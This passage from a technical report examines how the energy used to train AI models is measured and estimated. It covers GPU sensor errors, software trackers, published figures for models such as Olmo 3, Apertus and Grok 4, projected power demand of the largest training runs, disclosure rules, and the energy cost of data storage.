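That result came from inference, and some tests used only two of the eight chips. The gap should be smaller in training that keeps all eight busy. In the most demanding job that Newkirk and colleagues studied, the server averaged 7.8 kilowatts, while its eight H100s could draw at most about 5.6 kilowatts. With a PUE of 1.2, the facility would then use at least 1.7 times as much energy as the chips.

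There is no reliable factor for converting chip energy readings into the energy use of a whole system. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) reports average errors of 28% to 44%, depending on the model, for predictions of the energy of a whole system running a language model based on chip readings alone.

Meters on whole servers overstate a job's energy because they include equipment that the job did not use. Fischetti, who trained small language models on several university and cloud machines, found that the meter on a server shared with other users overstated one job's energy about elevenfold. On another machine, he was the only user but used only one of the server's eight cards. The server consumed 210.9 kilojoules, 3.9 times the card's 54.5. The seven idle cards, the ordinary processors and the fans accounted for the difference.

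Subtracting the idle power gives a third figure. The job raised the server's power by 349 watts and the card's by 270, so about 80 watts of the increase went to the equipment supporting the card. The third figure is the right one if the server would have been on anyway, but the full 210.9 kilojoules is more appropriate if the job kept the server from being switched off or used by someone else.

The accuracy of some instruments is better documented than that of others. Pasianotto and colleagues cite comparisons in which the power meters built into servers were within about 5% of external ones. Intel's processor counter has a correlation of 99% with the power drawn from the socket, but *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) reports finding no similar check for AMD processors, which Noor's servers used. A high correlation does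 not rule out a consistent error, since a counter that always showed half the true power would have a correlation of 100%. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that external meters are more accurate than sensors built into the chips, but need dedicated wiring and are hard to install across a large cluster.

### Errors in Nvidia's power sensor

Most measurements of AI energy rely on the sensor built into Nvidia's chips, which calculates power from the current flowing through a small resistor. In *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), Yang, Adámek and Armour tested the sensor on more than 70 chips and compared its readings with an external meter's on about 20 of them. They found an error of about 5% in either direction. Nvidia's documentation had given the error as 5 watts, but 5% of an H100's 700 watts is 35 watts.

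The error comes mainly from small differences between resistors, so on any one chip it stays nearly proportional to the power drawn. If one program uses less power than another on the same chip, the sensor will almost certainly show it. Comparisons between two chips are less reliable, because one sensor may read 5% high and the other 5% low.

Timing causes a separate error. The sensor updates its reading every 100 milliseconds, but on the A100, and in the "instant" reading on the H100, it averages only the last 25 milliseconds and leaves the other 75 unrecorded. Suppose a chip alternates between 50 milliseconds at 600 watts and 50 milliseconds at 200 watts. Its average power is 400 watts, but the reading will be 600 if the sensor's window always falls in the busy half, or 200 if it always falls in the quiet half.

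Yang and colleagues deliberately produced this situation by running a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds on an A100. The standard deviation of the errors across trials reached 30%. Adding a few 25-millisecond pauses during the test shifted the load relative to the sensor's window and reduced the standard deviation to below 5%.

They then measured nine real programs, including three AI models. When they ran each program once and used the raw readings, the energy figures were wrong by 39% on average and by up to 70%. They reduced the average error to 5%, roughly the resistor error, by repeating each program 32 times or for at least five seconds, running four trials with random delays, and discarding the readings from the start of each trial. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an external meter, notes that researchers often lengthen short programs by several orders of magnitude to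 collect enough samples.

Another remedy is to use the counter in Nvidia's data-centre chips that keeps a running total of energy used. Subtracting the total at the start of a job from the total at the end gives the job's energy, so the user does not have to sample power. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses this counter because power readings averaged over a second cannot resolve short bursts of activity. Fischetti used it too, and noted that many workstation and consumer cards do not have it. The counter presumably depends on the same resistor, so it would not remove the 5% error.

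The timing problem matters much less for a long training run than these tests might suggest. A 30-day run at ten readings a second yields about 26 million readings per chip, and training steps are unlikely to stay in time with the sensor for that long, so the errors from missed moments should mostly cancel out. The resistor error does not shrink with time. It might partly cancel across thousands of chips if some read high and others low, but both cards in the energy tests read about 5% low, and an error that all chips share would remain. About 5% is a reasonable allowance for error in the chips' part of a long run. That error is small compared with the energy that chip sensors do not cover.

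Newer hardware is not necessarily easier to measure. The GH200 combines an AI chip with an ordinary processor, and supercomputers such as JUPITER in Germany use it. Yang and colleagues found that its power readings covered only 20 of every 100 milliseconds for the AI chip and 10 for the processor. Nvidia's software presented one of its two power readings as the power of the AI chip, but that reading also included the processor.

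### Software trackers

Many researchers use a program that runs alongside the training job and adds up the energy it uses. CodeCarbon, a popular free tracker, reads the chip sensor and the processor counter, typically every 15 seconds, and multiplies each power reading by the time since the last one. If it cannot read the hardware, it assumes that the processor is drawing 50% of its rated power, according to *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026). Such failures are common on shared machines, where ordinary users may lack permission to read the processor counter.

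In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on a workstation with one Nvidia RTX 4090 card. He compared CodeCarbon's energy figures with those from a cheap meter at the wall socket, using a camera to record the meter's display. CodeCarbon's figures were always lower than the meter's, sometimes by as much as 40%, because it could not record the losses in the power supply or the energy used by fans and other parts.

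Fischer also tested a simpler method, which multiplies running time by a fixed power. It overestimated the energy used by small models and underestimated the energy used by large ones. The fixed value was 300 watts, taken from an online calculator, but the workstation drew up to 534 watts with the largest language models. Part of the error came from the calculator's table, since Nvidia rates the graphics card at 450 watts.

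These tests covered only inference on one machine. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023) compared trackers' figures with metered energy for training on several computers. CodeCarbon's figures were between 80% and 102% of the metered energy. Two similar trackers were less accurate, with CarbonTracker recording 64% to 85% and Eco2AI 50% to 68%.

The spread was even wider for very short jobs. For one 57-second run on a server with eight Nvidia V100 chips, estimates from seven tools ranged from 1.6 to 38 watt-hours, excluding the building's own energy use. The highest estimate came from an online calculator. It equals the energy eight chips would use at 300 watts each for 57 seconds, although the program used only one chip. A tracker that takes a reading every 15 seconds gets about four readings in such a run.

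Measurement tools also differ in their default settings. Green Algorithms multiplies its result by a PUE of 1.67 unless the user changes it, CarbonTracker by about 1.55, and Eco2AI by 1. CodeCarbon applies a PUE only for cloud providers. If all four recorded 100 kilowatt-hours at the same university server, they could report 167, 155, 100 and 100 kilowatt-hours respectively.

CodeCarbon seems to underestimate energy use by about 20% in typical use, so multiplying its result by 1.25 would make it more accurate on average, but its error varies too much for this to work in every case. Trackers are more dependable for comparing models on one machine, because their errors are mostly in the same direction. Fischer found that CodeCarbon followed the general pattern of energy use across his 50 models even where its absolute figures were quite inaccurate.

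### What to count as part of the run

Even with an accurate meter, researchers must decide which energy to count as part of a training run. This choice can change the result more than any sensor error.

**Idle time.** Servers use electricity while they wait for a repair, for data or for the next job. MeluXina's operators put the idle power at about 150 watts per A100, including its share of other equipment. If the developers of the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter model reserve their 125 servers for 40 days but train for only 30, the ten idle days use 54 megawatt-hours at 1.8 kilowatts per server. That adds about 8% to the run's 700 megawatt-hours.

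When a run crashes, the work since the last checkpoint is lost. The energy used for that work is included in a metered total but not in an estimate based on the finished model's FLOP. Experiments account for more energy than failed runs. Lakim and colleagues estimated 41.6 megawatt-hours for the final runs of all four Noor models and 59.1 for the whole project, including experiments, data processing, storage, data transfers and the researchers' own computers. The paper also gives 13 megawatt-hours for the largest model's chips and 22.9 when its processors and building are included, so any of four figures could be reported as Noor's energy use.

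The difference can be much greater at a commercial laboratory. Final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. If energy use was roughly proportional to spending, all R&D compute would have used about ten times as much energy as the final runs alone.

A job that fills one server needs little outside equipment, but a job on thousands of servers depends on network switches to pass results between them. The meters inside the servers don't measure the switches' power, so Newkirk and colleagues divided that power equally among the servers in each job.

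PUE is meant to cover cooling, but the fans inside a server count as computing equipment because they run on the server's power supply. If an operator replaces the fans with liquid cooling and outside pumps, some of the energy that was counted as computing is counted as building overhead instead. PUE also changes with the weather. At the data centre in Trieste, it ranged from 1.25 to 1.60 during the measurements and tended to rise with the outdoor temperature. The same job could therefore use 28% more electricity at one time than at another. Pasianotto and colleagues recommend using the PUE measured during the job.

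Making chips and servers takes energy before any training starts. Lakim and colleagues left this energy out because manufacturers publish so little about it. The available studies mostly estimate carbon emissions rather than energy. In the studies Newkirk and colleagues cite, manufacture accounts for 2% to 8% of lifetime emissions for ordinary business computers. For Google's AI chips, the share was about 10%, or 30% if the operator gets credit for buying carbon-free electricity. Anyone who includes the energy of manufacture also has to divide it among all the jobs the equipment will do in its lifetime.

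Two published figures are comparable only if these boundaries are the same for both. A useful report therefore gives the energy used by the computing equipment, the PUE and the chip-hours separately, so readers can add or remove items.

### Efficiency per FLOP, per run and per result

Energy efficiency can be measured per FLOP, per run or per result. Efficiency per FLOP is the amount of calculation done per unit of energy, and it depends mainly on the hardware and how well the software uses it. Efficiency per run is the number of complete training runs per unit of energy, so it also depends on how much calculation each run needs. Efficiency per result is the number of models that reach a stated standard, such as a given accuracy, per unit of energy, including the energy used by attempts that fell short. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, 2025)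 uses a definition close to efficiency per result, relating the resources used to the quality of the outcome.

These measures can rank the same two systems differently. Suppose system A performs 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP per run and uses 900 megawatt-hours. System B uses a shortcut that reduces the calculation to 0.80 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the energy to 800 megawatt-hours, but only six out of ten runs on it reach the required accuracy, compared with nine out of ten on system A.

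| Energy used, in megawatt-hours | System A | System B | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 10²¹ FLOP | 0.87 | 1.00 | A |
| Per run | 900 | 800 | B |
| Per model that reaches the required accuracy | 1,000 | 1,333 | A |

The first row would matter most to a company that sells computing time, and the last row to a researcher who needs one working model.

Measurements show that splitting a training job across more servers can increase the energy it uses. Newkirk and colleagues' analysis included three jobs that fine-tuned the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model until it reached the same score. One server used 3.4 kilowatt-hours, eight servers used 5.4 and 64 servers used 12.1. The 64-server job drew less power per server than the one-server job and finished in about two minutes instead of 30, but used 3.6 times as much energy. Such a short job probably spends much of its time starting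 up and exchanging data, so the increase may be much smaller for a run of several weeks.

The accuracy target can change which training method uses the least energy. Fischetti tested a method that trains on each batch of data four times in a row before fetching the next one. Each step takes as many FLOP as in ordinary training. With large batches, the method needed 1.44 times as much chip energy as ordinary training to reach one level of accuracy, but only 0.88 times as much to reach a higher level in a later experiment. The two experiments ran mostly on different kinds of card, so the target may not account for all of the change.

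Making a model smaller does not always reduce the energy used to train it. In *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, Mei and Stamp (2025) compressed nine image classifiers in three ways and recorded the electricity used in training. Neither removing parameters that contributed little nor replacing large tables of parameters with products of smaller ones saved a significant amount of energy. Storing the parameters with fewer digits reduced energy use in almost every case.

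## How much energy training runs have used

Most language models with a published energy figure took between about 50 and 5,000 megawatt-hours to train. The best available estimate for Grok 4, a leading commercial model that xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, is about 310,000 megawatt-hours.

The best of these figures come from developers who metered the electricity used by at least part of their equipment. Other developers calculated the energy from the chips' running time and an assumed power draw. For most commercial models, the only figures are outsiders' estimates, in which even the running time is partly a guess.

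### A famous estimate and its correction

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated the emissions from training several language models. Its highest and best-known estimate, 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO₂, was for Google's neural architecture search, in which a program tried out many model designs to find a good one. The search produced a design called the Evolved Transformer.

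Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) recalculated the figure in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, using details of the actual search, and got 7.5 megawatt-hours and 3.2 tonnes of CO₂, 88 times less than the original estimate. Google's researchers had tested the candidate designs on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the good ones. Strubell and colleagues had mistakenly assumed full-size tasks throughout, which made their energy figure 18.7 times too high even for an average organisation. The remaining factor of 4.7 came from Google's chips and data centre, which were more efficient than average.

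The press then made the error worse by presenting the search's energy use as that of training one model. Training an ordinary model of that generation took about 316 kilowatt-hours in an average American data centre, a twenty-fourth of what the search actually used. A search also doesn't have to be repeated for each model. Google reused the Evolved Transformer design in a chatbot called Meena, and this saved 48.5 tonnes of CO₂, 15 times what the search had emitted. Most of Patterson's co-authors worked at Google and had an interest in a low figure, but they had information that outsiders lacked, and their explanation of the error is specific.

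The same paper contains the standard figure for GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI supplied measurements of the chips' average power and speed, and of the data centre's PUE:

10,000 chips × 330 watts × 355 hours × 1.10 ≈ 1,290 megawatt-hours

The published figure for training GPT-3 is 1,287 megawatt-hours. Google's large models from 2019 and 2020 took between 24 and 232 megawatt-hours. GShard-600B used the least, and it has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses only 0.25% of them for each token. A model's total number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to its training energy.

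An international research project trained BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. According to the developers' paper, *BLOOM* (2022), training took 433 megawatt-hours, compared with 324 for a similar model called OPT. BLOOM still had lower emissions, 25 tonnes compared with OPT's 70, because French electricity is mostly nuclear.

BLOOM's developers also counted emissions from sources other than the training run. *An Exploratory Literature Study on Sharing and Energy Use of Language Models* (2023) cites a total of 81 tonnes, of which 30% came from training, 14% from manufacturing the equipment and 55% from idle equipment. If the idle equipment ran on the same electricity supply as the training, it used nearly 800 megawatt-hours, almost twice as much as the training did.

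### Recent open models

The most detailed recent account covers Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the chips' power several times a second. To account for the rest of the data centre, which they did not meter, they multiplied the chips' energy by 1.74 for other computing equipment and by a PUE of 1.2. This gave 1,947 megawatt-hours for all the final runs. The larger model's pretraining, the long first stage on general text, accounted for 1,423 of these.

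*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the institute's models, estimated each run's energy use by measuring the GPUs in one server and scaling up to all the servers. It included the building's overhead but left out CPUs, fans and other equipment, so its figures are too low.

*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) bases its estimate for Lucie 7B, a French model, on the electricity used by the H100 section of the Jean Zay supercomputer over 273 days. Scaled to a year and including storage and cooling, this came to 10,299 megawatt-hours for about 11.39 million chip-hours, or 0.90 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour. Lucie took 574,564 chip-hours, so its share is about 520 megawatt-hours. The electricity readings start in April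 2025, and the paper presenting Lucie came out in March 2025, so the readings cover later jobs on the same machine.

Apertus is a Swiss model with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that pretraining the larger version used 5,000 megawatt-hours. The estimate is not based on power readings. It assumes 90 days on 4,096 GH200 chips at 560 watts each, which the developers considered realistic once the system was working properly. The actual run took about 6 million chip-hours, excluding failures, downtime and some other overheads, or about 3,400 megawatt-hours at the same power. For the next version, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) multiplies logged chip-hours by the same 560 watts and gives 1,100 megawatt-hours for the production runs. This figure is lower partly because the developers continued training existing models.

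Meta's reports on its Llama models cover only final training runs and estimate energy use from the chips' rated power. Morrison, Na and colleagues list 81 megawatt-hours for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 162 megawatt-hours for the 13-billion-parameter version. For the later Llama 3.1 8B, they could list only emissions, which were 420 tonnes.

| Model | Energy, in megawatt-hours | Chips | Basis of the figure | What it covers |
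|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | 1,947 | H100 | Metered chips, with estimates for the rest | Final runs, whole data centre |
| OLMo 2 7B | 157 | H100 | Metered chips in one server | Final run, chips and building overhead |
| OLMo 2 13B | 230 | H100 | Metered chips in one server | Final run, chips and building overhead |
| Lucie 7B | about 520 | H100 | Metered supercomputer, divided by chip-hours | Pretraining, whole data centre |
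| Apertus 70B | about 5,000 | GH200 | Computed from an assumed duration and power | Pretraining, computing only |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B and 70B | about 1,100 | GH200 | Computed from logged chip-hours and assumed power | Production runs that continued earlier training |
| Llama 2 13B | 162 | A100 | Computed from rated power | Final run |

(The letter B stands for billions of parameters.)

Olmo 3's figure can be checked against Lucie's, because both models were trained on H100s. Olmo 3's total averages 1.31 kilowatts per chip, compared with 0.90 at Jean Zay. Some of Jean Zay's jobs probably used the chips less intensively, but the factor of 1.74 may also be too high. In the most demanding job that Newkirk and colleagues metered, each H100 and its share of the server drew 0.98 kilowatts, or 1.17 with a PUE of 1.2. At that rate, Olmo 3's final runs would have used about 1,740 megawatt-hours, 11%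 less than the published figure. Including the energy used by network switches would close part of the gap.

Differences in running time matter much more. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used 304 megawatt-hours for 6 trillion tokens. Lucie, which is the same size, used about 520 megawatt-hours for a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens, more than four times as much energy per token. By the six-FLOP rule, Olmo 3's chips ran at about 30% utilisation and Lucie's at about 5%, if the 2.3 trillion tokens include everything Lucie was trained on. Lucie's run drew less power per chip but needed many more chip-hours for the same amount of training.

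### The estimate for Grok 4

Outsiders can closely estimate a developer's reported figure if they know the hardware and the running time. *Made in Hungary* (2026) reconstructed the emissions from training a small Hungarian model called RACKA and came within 3.5% of the reported 1,290 kilograms of CO₂, though the match may show only that both figures came from the same formula. By contrast, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, estimated 220 tonnes for BLOOM, well above the published totals of about 50 to 80 tonnes.

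For Grok 4, Epoch AI had to estimate the running time as well. It started from what was known about the training of Grok 3, the previous model, and used xAI's public statements to judge how much more computing Grok 4 had needed. This gave 246 million H100-hours:

246 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 315 gigawatt-hours

The 0.7 kilowatts is the H100's maximum power. The factor of 2.03 accounts for other computing equipment, 1.2 is the PUE, and 0.75 is the approximate ratio of average to peak power. Epoch's result is 310 gigawatt-hours, 160 times the figure for Olmo 3's final runs.

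The hardware assumptions, which amount to 1.28 kilowatts per chip, are reasonable. Using the 1.17 kilowatts from Newkirk and colleagues' measurements would lower the total only to about 290 gigawatt-hours. The number of chip-hours is much less certain because xAI's statements were often vague, and any error in it changes the total by the same proportion. The estimate is good evidence that training Grok 4 used hundreds of gigawatt-hours, but it is not precise to the nearest ten.

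Comparisons with household use depend on which energy is counted. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes that 310 gigawatt-hours would power a town of 4,000 Americans for a year. That is true if the comparison includes all the energy Americans use, such as fuel for vehicles and industry. At the 29 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day that Ostrovsky gives for an average home, the same energy would supply about 29,000 homes for a year.

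### Power demand of the largest runs

Electricity companies have to plan for the power the largest runs draw as well as the energy they use. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, puts the largest runs of 2025 at 100 to 150 megawatts each. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in early 2023 on a cluster that drew 22 megawatts.

EPRI and Epoch explain the growth with three quantities. More compute requires more power, while more efficient hardware and longer runs reduce the power needed for a given amount of compute. Therefore:

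growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

In their example, compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency by 40% and duration by 26%:

4 ÷ (1.40 × 1.26) ≈ 2.27

Power thus grows about 2.3-fold a year, close to the 2.2-fold annual growth they observed for the leading models from 2018 to 2025. Energy grows faster, by 4 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 2.9-fold a year with the same numbers, because spreading a run over more time reduces the power it needs but not the energy it uses.

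EPRI and Epoch AI assume that until 2030 compute will grow 4.2-fold a year and efficiency by 33% to 52% a year. They expect the length of runs to grow by only 10% to 20% a year, because many runs already take more than 100 days and developers want to move on to new ideas. Under these assumptions, power grows between 2.3-fold and 2.9-fold a year. They project that the largest run will draw 1 to 2 gigawatts in 2028 and more than 4 in 2030. Epoch AI's own summary gives a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts for 2030.

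A run that drew 4 gigawatts for 150 days would use 14.4 terawatt-hours, about 1.5% of the 945 to 1,000 terawatt-hours the IEA has projected for all data centres in 2030. The power would not have to come from one place, because developers have already synchronised training between data centres 15 to 50 miles apart.

The method's weakness is that its three quantities affect one another, as EPRI and Epoch acknowledge. If runs stop getting longer, developers may build larger clusters, as the forecast implies, or they may accept slower growth in compute. They may also use more efficient chips to do more computation rather than to save power. Better training methods add uncertainty too. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute, on a cluster that needed only around 3 megawatts. But past improvements of this kind have not stopped total compute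 from growing, and American companies increased their AI investment after DeepSeek's success.

The figure of 100 to 150 megawatts for 2025 fits Grok 4 only if xAI used about 100,000 chips. At 1.28 kilowatts each, they would have drawn 128 megawatts and finished in 102 days. But xAI doubled its Memphis data centre to 200,000 chips during 2025, and EPRI notes that it is unclear how many were used for Grok 4. With all 200,000, the run would have used the same total energy in about 51 days but drawn about 256 megawatts, well above the published range.

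As of the second half of 2026, the projection of 1 to 2 gigawatts for 2028 looks plausible, though the evidence comes from trends and construction plans. Ostrovsky, who writes for Epoch, reported in July that the power needed for a leading model was still roughly doubling every year and could reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. The first phase of a new Meta data centre, with a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, is due by early 2028. This is consistent with the projection, but Meta may divide that capacity between many jobs. If power kept growing 2.2-fold a year, the largest run of 2026 would use 220 to 330 megawatts, but there appears to be no public measurement to compare with this.

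### Adding experiments and failed runs

Olmo 3 is an example of how much an energy total can grow when it includes more than the final runs. Morrison, Smith and Strubell recorded the chip-hours and power of their development work, which included experiments, abandoned runs and tests of different settings. They also counted the synthetic data they produced on Frontier, an American public supercomputer. They published emissions for the development work and the synthetic data, and dividing these by their figure of 0.332 kilograms of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour gives the energy.

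| Part of the project | Energy, in megawatt-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 1,947 | 16% |
| Experiments and failed runs | about 8,300 | 68% |
| Synthetic data | about 2,030 | 17% |
| Total | about 12,300 | |

The whole project therefore used 6.3 times as much energy as the final runs, or 5.3 times without the synthetic data. The figure for synthetic data is less reliable because it is based on an average of 200 watts per processor.

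Pretraining and the next stage, in which the developers trained the models on more carefully chosen data, accounted for three-quarters of the chip-hours spent on development. Development used 97.5% of the chip-hours in that next stage, because the developers tried many mixtures of data and the final runs were short. Development's share was lowest in pretraining, at 68.5%.

Reinforcement learning used a lot of energy even in the final runs. The developers made two versions of each model, one that reasons at length before answering and one that answers directly. After the shared training stages, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version took another 98 megawatt-hours and the direct version another 6. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which the reasoning model generated attempts averaging more than 10,000 tokens. The chips that updated the model spent about 75% of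 their time waiting for these attempts. Still, the 98 megawatt-hours were only 7% of the energy used to pretrain the model.

Development used a much smaller share of energy in the institute's earlier projects. Morrison, Na and colleagues counted 813 development runs that used 459 megawatt-hours, while final training used 913 megawatt-hours. Development thus made up a third of the total. The Olmo 3 paper gives the earlier share as about 50%, but that is the ratio of development to final training, so the increase to over 80% is larger than the paper suggests. Morrison, Smith and Strubell attribute the increase to the number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments.

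Other projects fall between these two or below them. Apertus 1.5 used about 5,000 megawatt-hours in total, roughly 4.5 times the 1,100 used for its production runs. Part of the difference comes from a last stage of training meant to align the 70-billion-parameter model with a charter of values. The developers left the result out of the release because the model had become worse at mathematics, a problem they later traced to inconsistent settings in the software that splits text into tokens. For Noor, the estimates by Lakim and colleagues imply that experiments and final runs together used only 1.3 times as much energy as the final runs alone.

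Failed runs are easy to miss in any such count. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes the faults that interrupted the first Apertus project. A bug in the operating system frequently crashed servers during long jobs, and another in Nvidia's software made large jobs almost certain to crash as they started. Slow shared storage also reduced training speed. The chips used electricity throughout, but the published figure of 6 million chip-hours excludes time lost to failures.

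No single multiplier can therefore convert the energy of a final run into a project's total. A factor of about five is consistent with Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, and with Denain and Wu's finding that final runs take 10% to 23% of companies' R&D compute spending. The same factor would put Grok 4's total at about 1.5 terawatt-hours, but nothing is publicly known about how many experiments xAI ran.

### Who publishes energy figures, and who has to

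Most developers publish no energy figure, and the makers of commercial models rarely do. Google's report on its open Gemma models gives one emissions total for pretraining, without breaking it down by model or stating the electricity used. *Made in Hungary* describes similar gaps among smaller developers. The paper on one 13-billion-parameter model states that training took four months on 96 chips made by SambaNova, but gives no power or energy figure. The paper on another model, ChatPULI, doesn't state the energy used or how long training took.

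The European Union's AI Act requires providers to record some of this information but does not make it public. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A provider that does not know this figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used. Providers must supply the documentation on request to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which must protect trade secrets. Providers must also give information to companies that build products on their models, but the list of required information, in Annex XII, does not include energy consumption.

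The Act exempts free and open-source models from this documentation unless they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Apertus 70B took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Léobet and colleagues state that Lucie is outside the systemic-risk category. The exemption therefore covers some of the developers who have published the most about their energy use.

The main argument for publishing energy figures is that developers can record them easily, while outsiders' estimates can be badly wrong. Patterson and colleagues drew this lesson from the architecture search and urged researchers to publish their own measurements. They also hoped that if energy use became a standard measure of a model's quality, developers would compete to reduce it. Morrison, Smith and Strubell argue that full accounting is practical, citing their own records, which cover every stage of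 Olmo 3. They ask other developers to report at least the ratio of the energy used in development to that used in the final run.

A company's strongest reason to keep a training run's energy use private is commercial. Anyone who knows the energy used and the type of chip can work out the chip-hours, and from those the approximate cost and amount of training. Competitors could then see how much the company had invested in a model. Published figures can also mislead, as the estimate for the architecture search did, and outsiders cannot check what a developer reports about its experiments.

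Stating what a figure covers would prevent some misunderstandings. The commercial objection is more serious, but it applies mainly to figures for individual models. A company could publish one annual total for all its training and experiments, which would give grid planners much of what they need while revealing little to competitors about any particular model.

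## The energy cost of storing data

Storing a language model and its training text takes very little energy compared with training the model. Storage can still use a lot of energy for projects that work with video and for recommender systems, which read petabytes of user data during training (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). It also uses a lot of energy when researchers save a model's internal calculations.

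### Storage's share of data centre electricity

The IEA estimates that storage systems used about 5% of the roughly 415 terawatt-hours of electricity that data centres consumed in 2024, which comes to about 21 terawatt-hours. It defines storage systems as devices for centralised storage and backup, so the figure excludes the drives inside servers. It also excludes cooling, which the IEA counts separately.

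Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) gives a higher share for the United States: 16 of 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 9%, again without cooling. That would be about three-quarters of the IEA's figure for storage worldwide, which seems too high, because the IEA's projections imply that American data centres used about 185 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 45% of the total for all data centres. The true share for storage could be anywhere from 5% to 9%.

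Both shares would be higher if storage included the processors, memory and fans that sit in racks with the drives. Lawrence Berkeley counted only the drives, multiplying their number by an average power per drive. *A Call for Research on Storage Emissions* (McAllister, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the energy use of storage racks at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Drives accounted for 48% of the energy in racks built around disks and 39% in racks built around flash memory. If American storage racks are similar, the drives' 16 terawatt-hours would mean 33 to 41 for the whole racks, or about a fifth of all data centre electricity. Lawrence Berkeley presumably counts much of the difference under servers.

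Storage racks cause 24% of the emissions from running Azure's general-purpose cloud. Including the drives inside other servers, which the IEA's storage category omits, raises storage's share to 33%. The share should be much lower in data centres full of AI chips, because the chips use so much more power than ordinary servers.

The growth of AI is already reducing storage's share of the total. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) updates the Lawrence Berkeley estimates and projects that American data centres will use 464 terawatt-hours in 2028. The earlier report projected 22 terawatt-hours for storage in that year, which would be 4.7% of the new total. The update kept the earlier storage assumptions because they gave proportions similar to those of Omdia, a market research firm. It is therefore not an independent check on the storage figure.

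### Why disks, flash and tape differ

A hard disk stores data on magnetic platters that a motor keeps spinning, whether or not anyone is reading them. Its power use therefore depends little on how busy it is. At one point in a week of measurements at Azure, requests to a group of disk servers rose by 61% while the servers' power draw stayed the same. A disk's power use also depends little on its capacity, so the watts per terabyte fall as manufacturers fit more data onto each platter.

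Flash drives store data in memory chips and have no moving parts. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory assumes that they use electricity mainly while reading or writing, but leaving them idle may save little. When requests to a group of flash servers at Azure fell by 28%, power fell by 0.04%. That measurement covered whole servers, so it doesn't show how much the drives' own power use changed.

A magnetic tape cartridge uses no power on the shelf, but reading it means fetching it, loading it into a drive and winding to the right place. In *The Environmental Footprint of Data Storage*, Berthelot and Schien (2025) describe tape as suited to large amounts of rarely read data, and flash to small amounts that are read often. There seems to be no good public figure for tape's watts per terabyte. McAllister and colleagues cite an estimate that tape could reduce emissions per bit by 87%, but the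 estimate leaves out the robots that fetch the cartridges and the climate control that tape needs.

For disks and flash, watts per terabyte can be worked out from two sources. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory gives an average of 6.4 watts for a disk in 2025 and 11 watts for a modern flash drive. McAllister and colleagues describe a server enclosure with 88 disks, which holds 2.6 petabytes with the largest disks of 2024, and another with 16 flash drives, which holds 246 terabytes:

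88 × 6.4 watts ÷ 2,600 terabytes ≈ 0.22 watts per terabyte for disk

16 × 11 watts ÷ 246 terabytes ≈ 0.72 watts per terabyte for flash

Older disks are much less efficient. With the disks available in 2017, the same enclosure held 1.2 petabytes, which gives 0.47 watts per terabyte.

The rest of the rack uses more energy than the drives. Disks account for 41% of the energy used by Azure's disk racks, which also contain some flash, and flash drives account for 38% in its flash racks. Dividing the drives' power per terabyte by these shares gives 0.53 watts per terabyte for a disk rack and 1.9 for a flash rack. The flash rack uses 3.6 times as much, close to Azure's own figure of about four.

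American data centres had an average PUE of 1.4 in 2023, so cooling and other building overhead add another 40% to both figures. Smith and colleagues put the PUE at only 1.145 for sites that house AI equipment.

Operators also store redundant data because drives fail. Some keep three full copies. Others use erasure coding, which takes less space. It splits the data into blocks and adds extra blocks from which lost ones can be rebuilt. If an operator adds four extra blocks to every ten, any four of the fourteen can fail without loss of data, and the data takes up 1.4 times its original size. McAllister and colleagues report that today's data centres mostly use erasure coding.

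| Watts per terabyte of data | Disk | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Drives only | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| With the rest of the rack | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| With building overhead (PUE of 1.4) | 0.74 | 2.6 |
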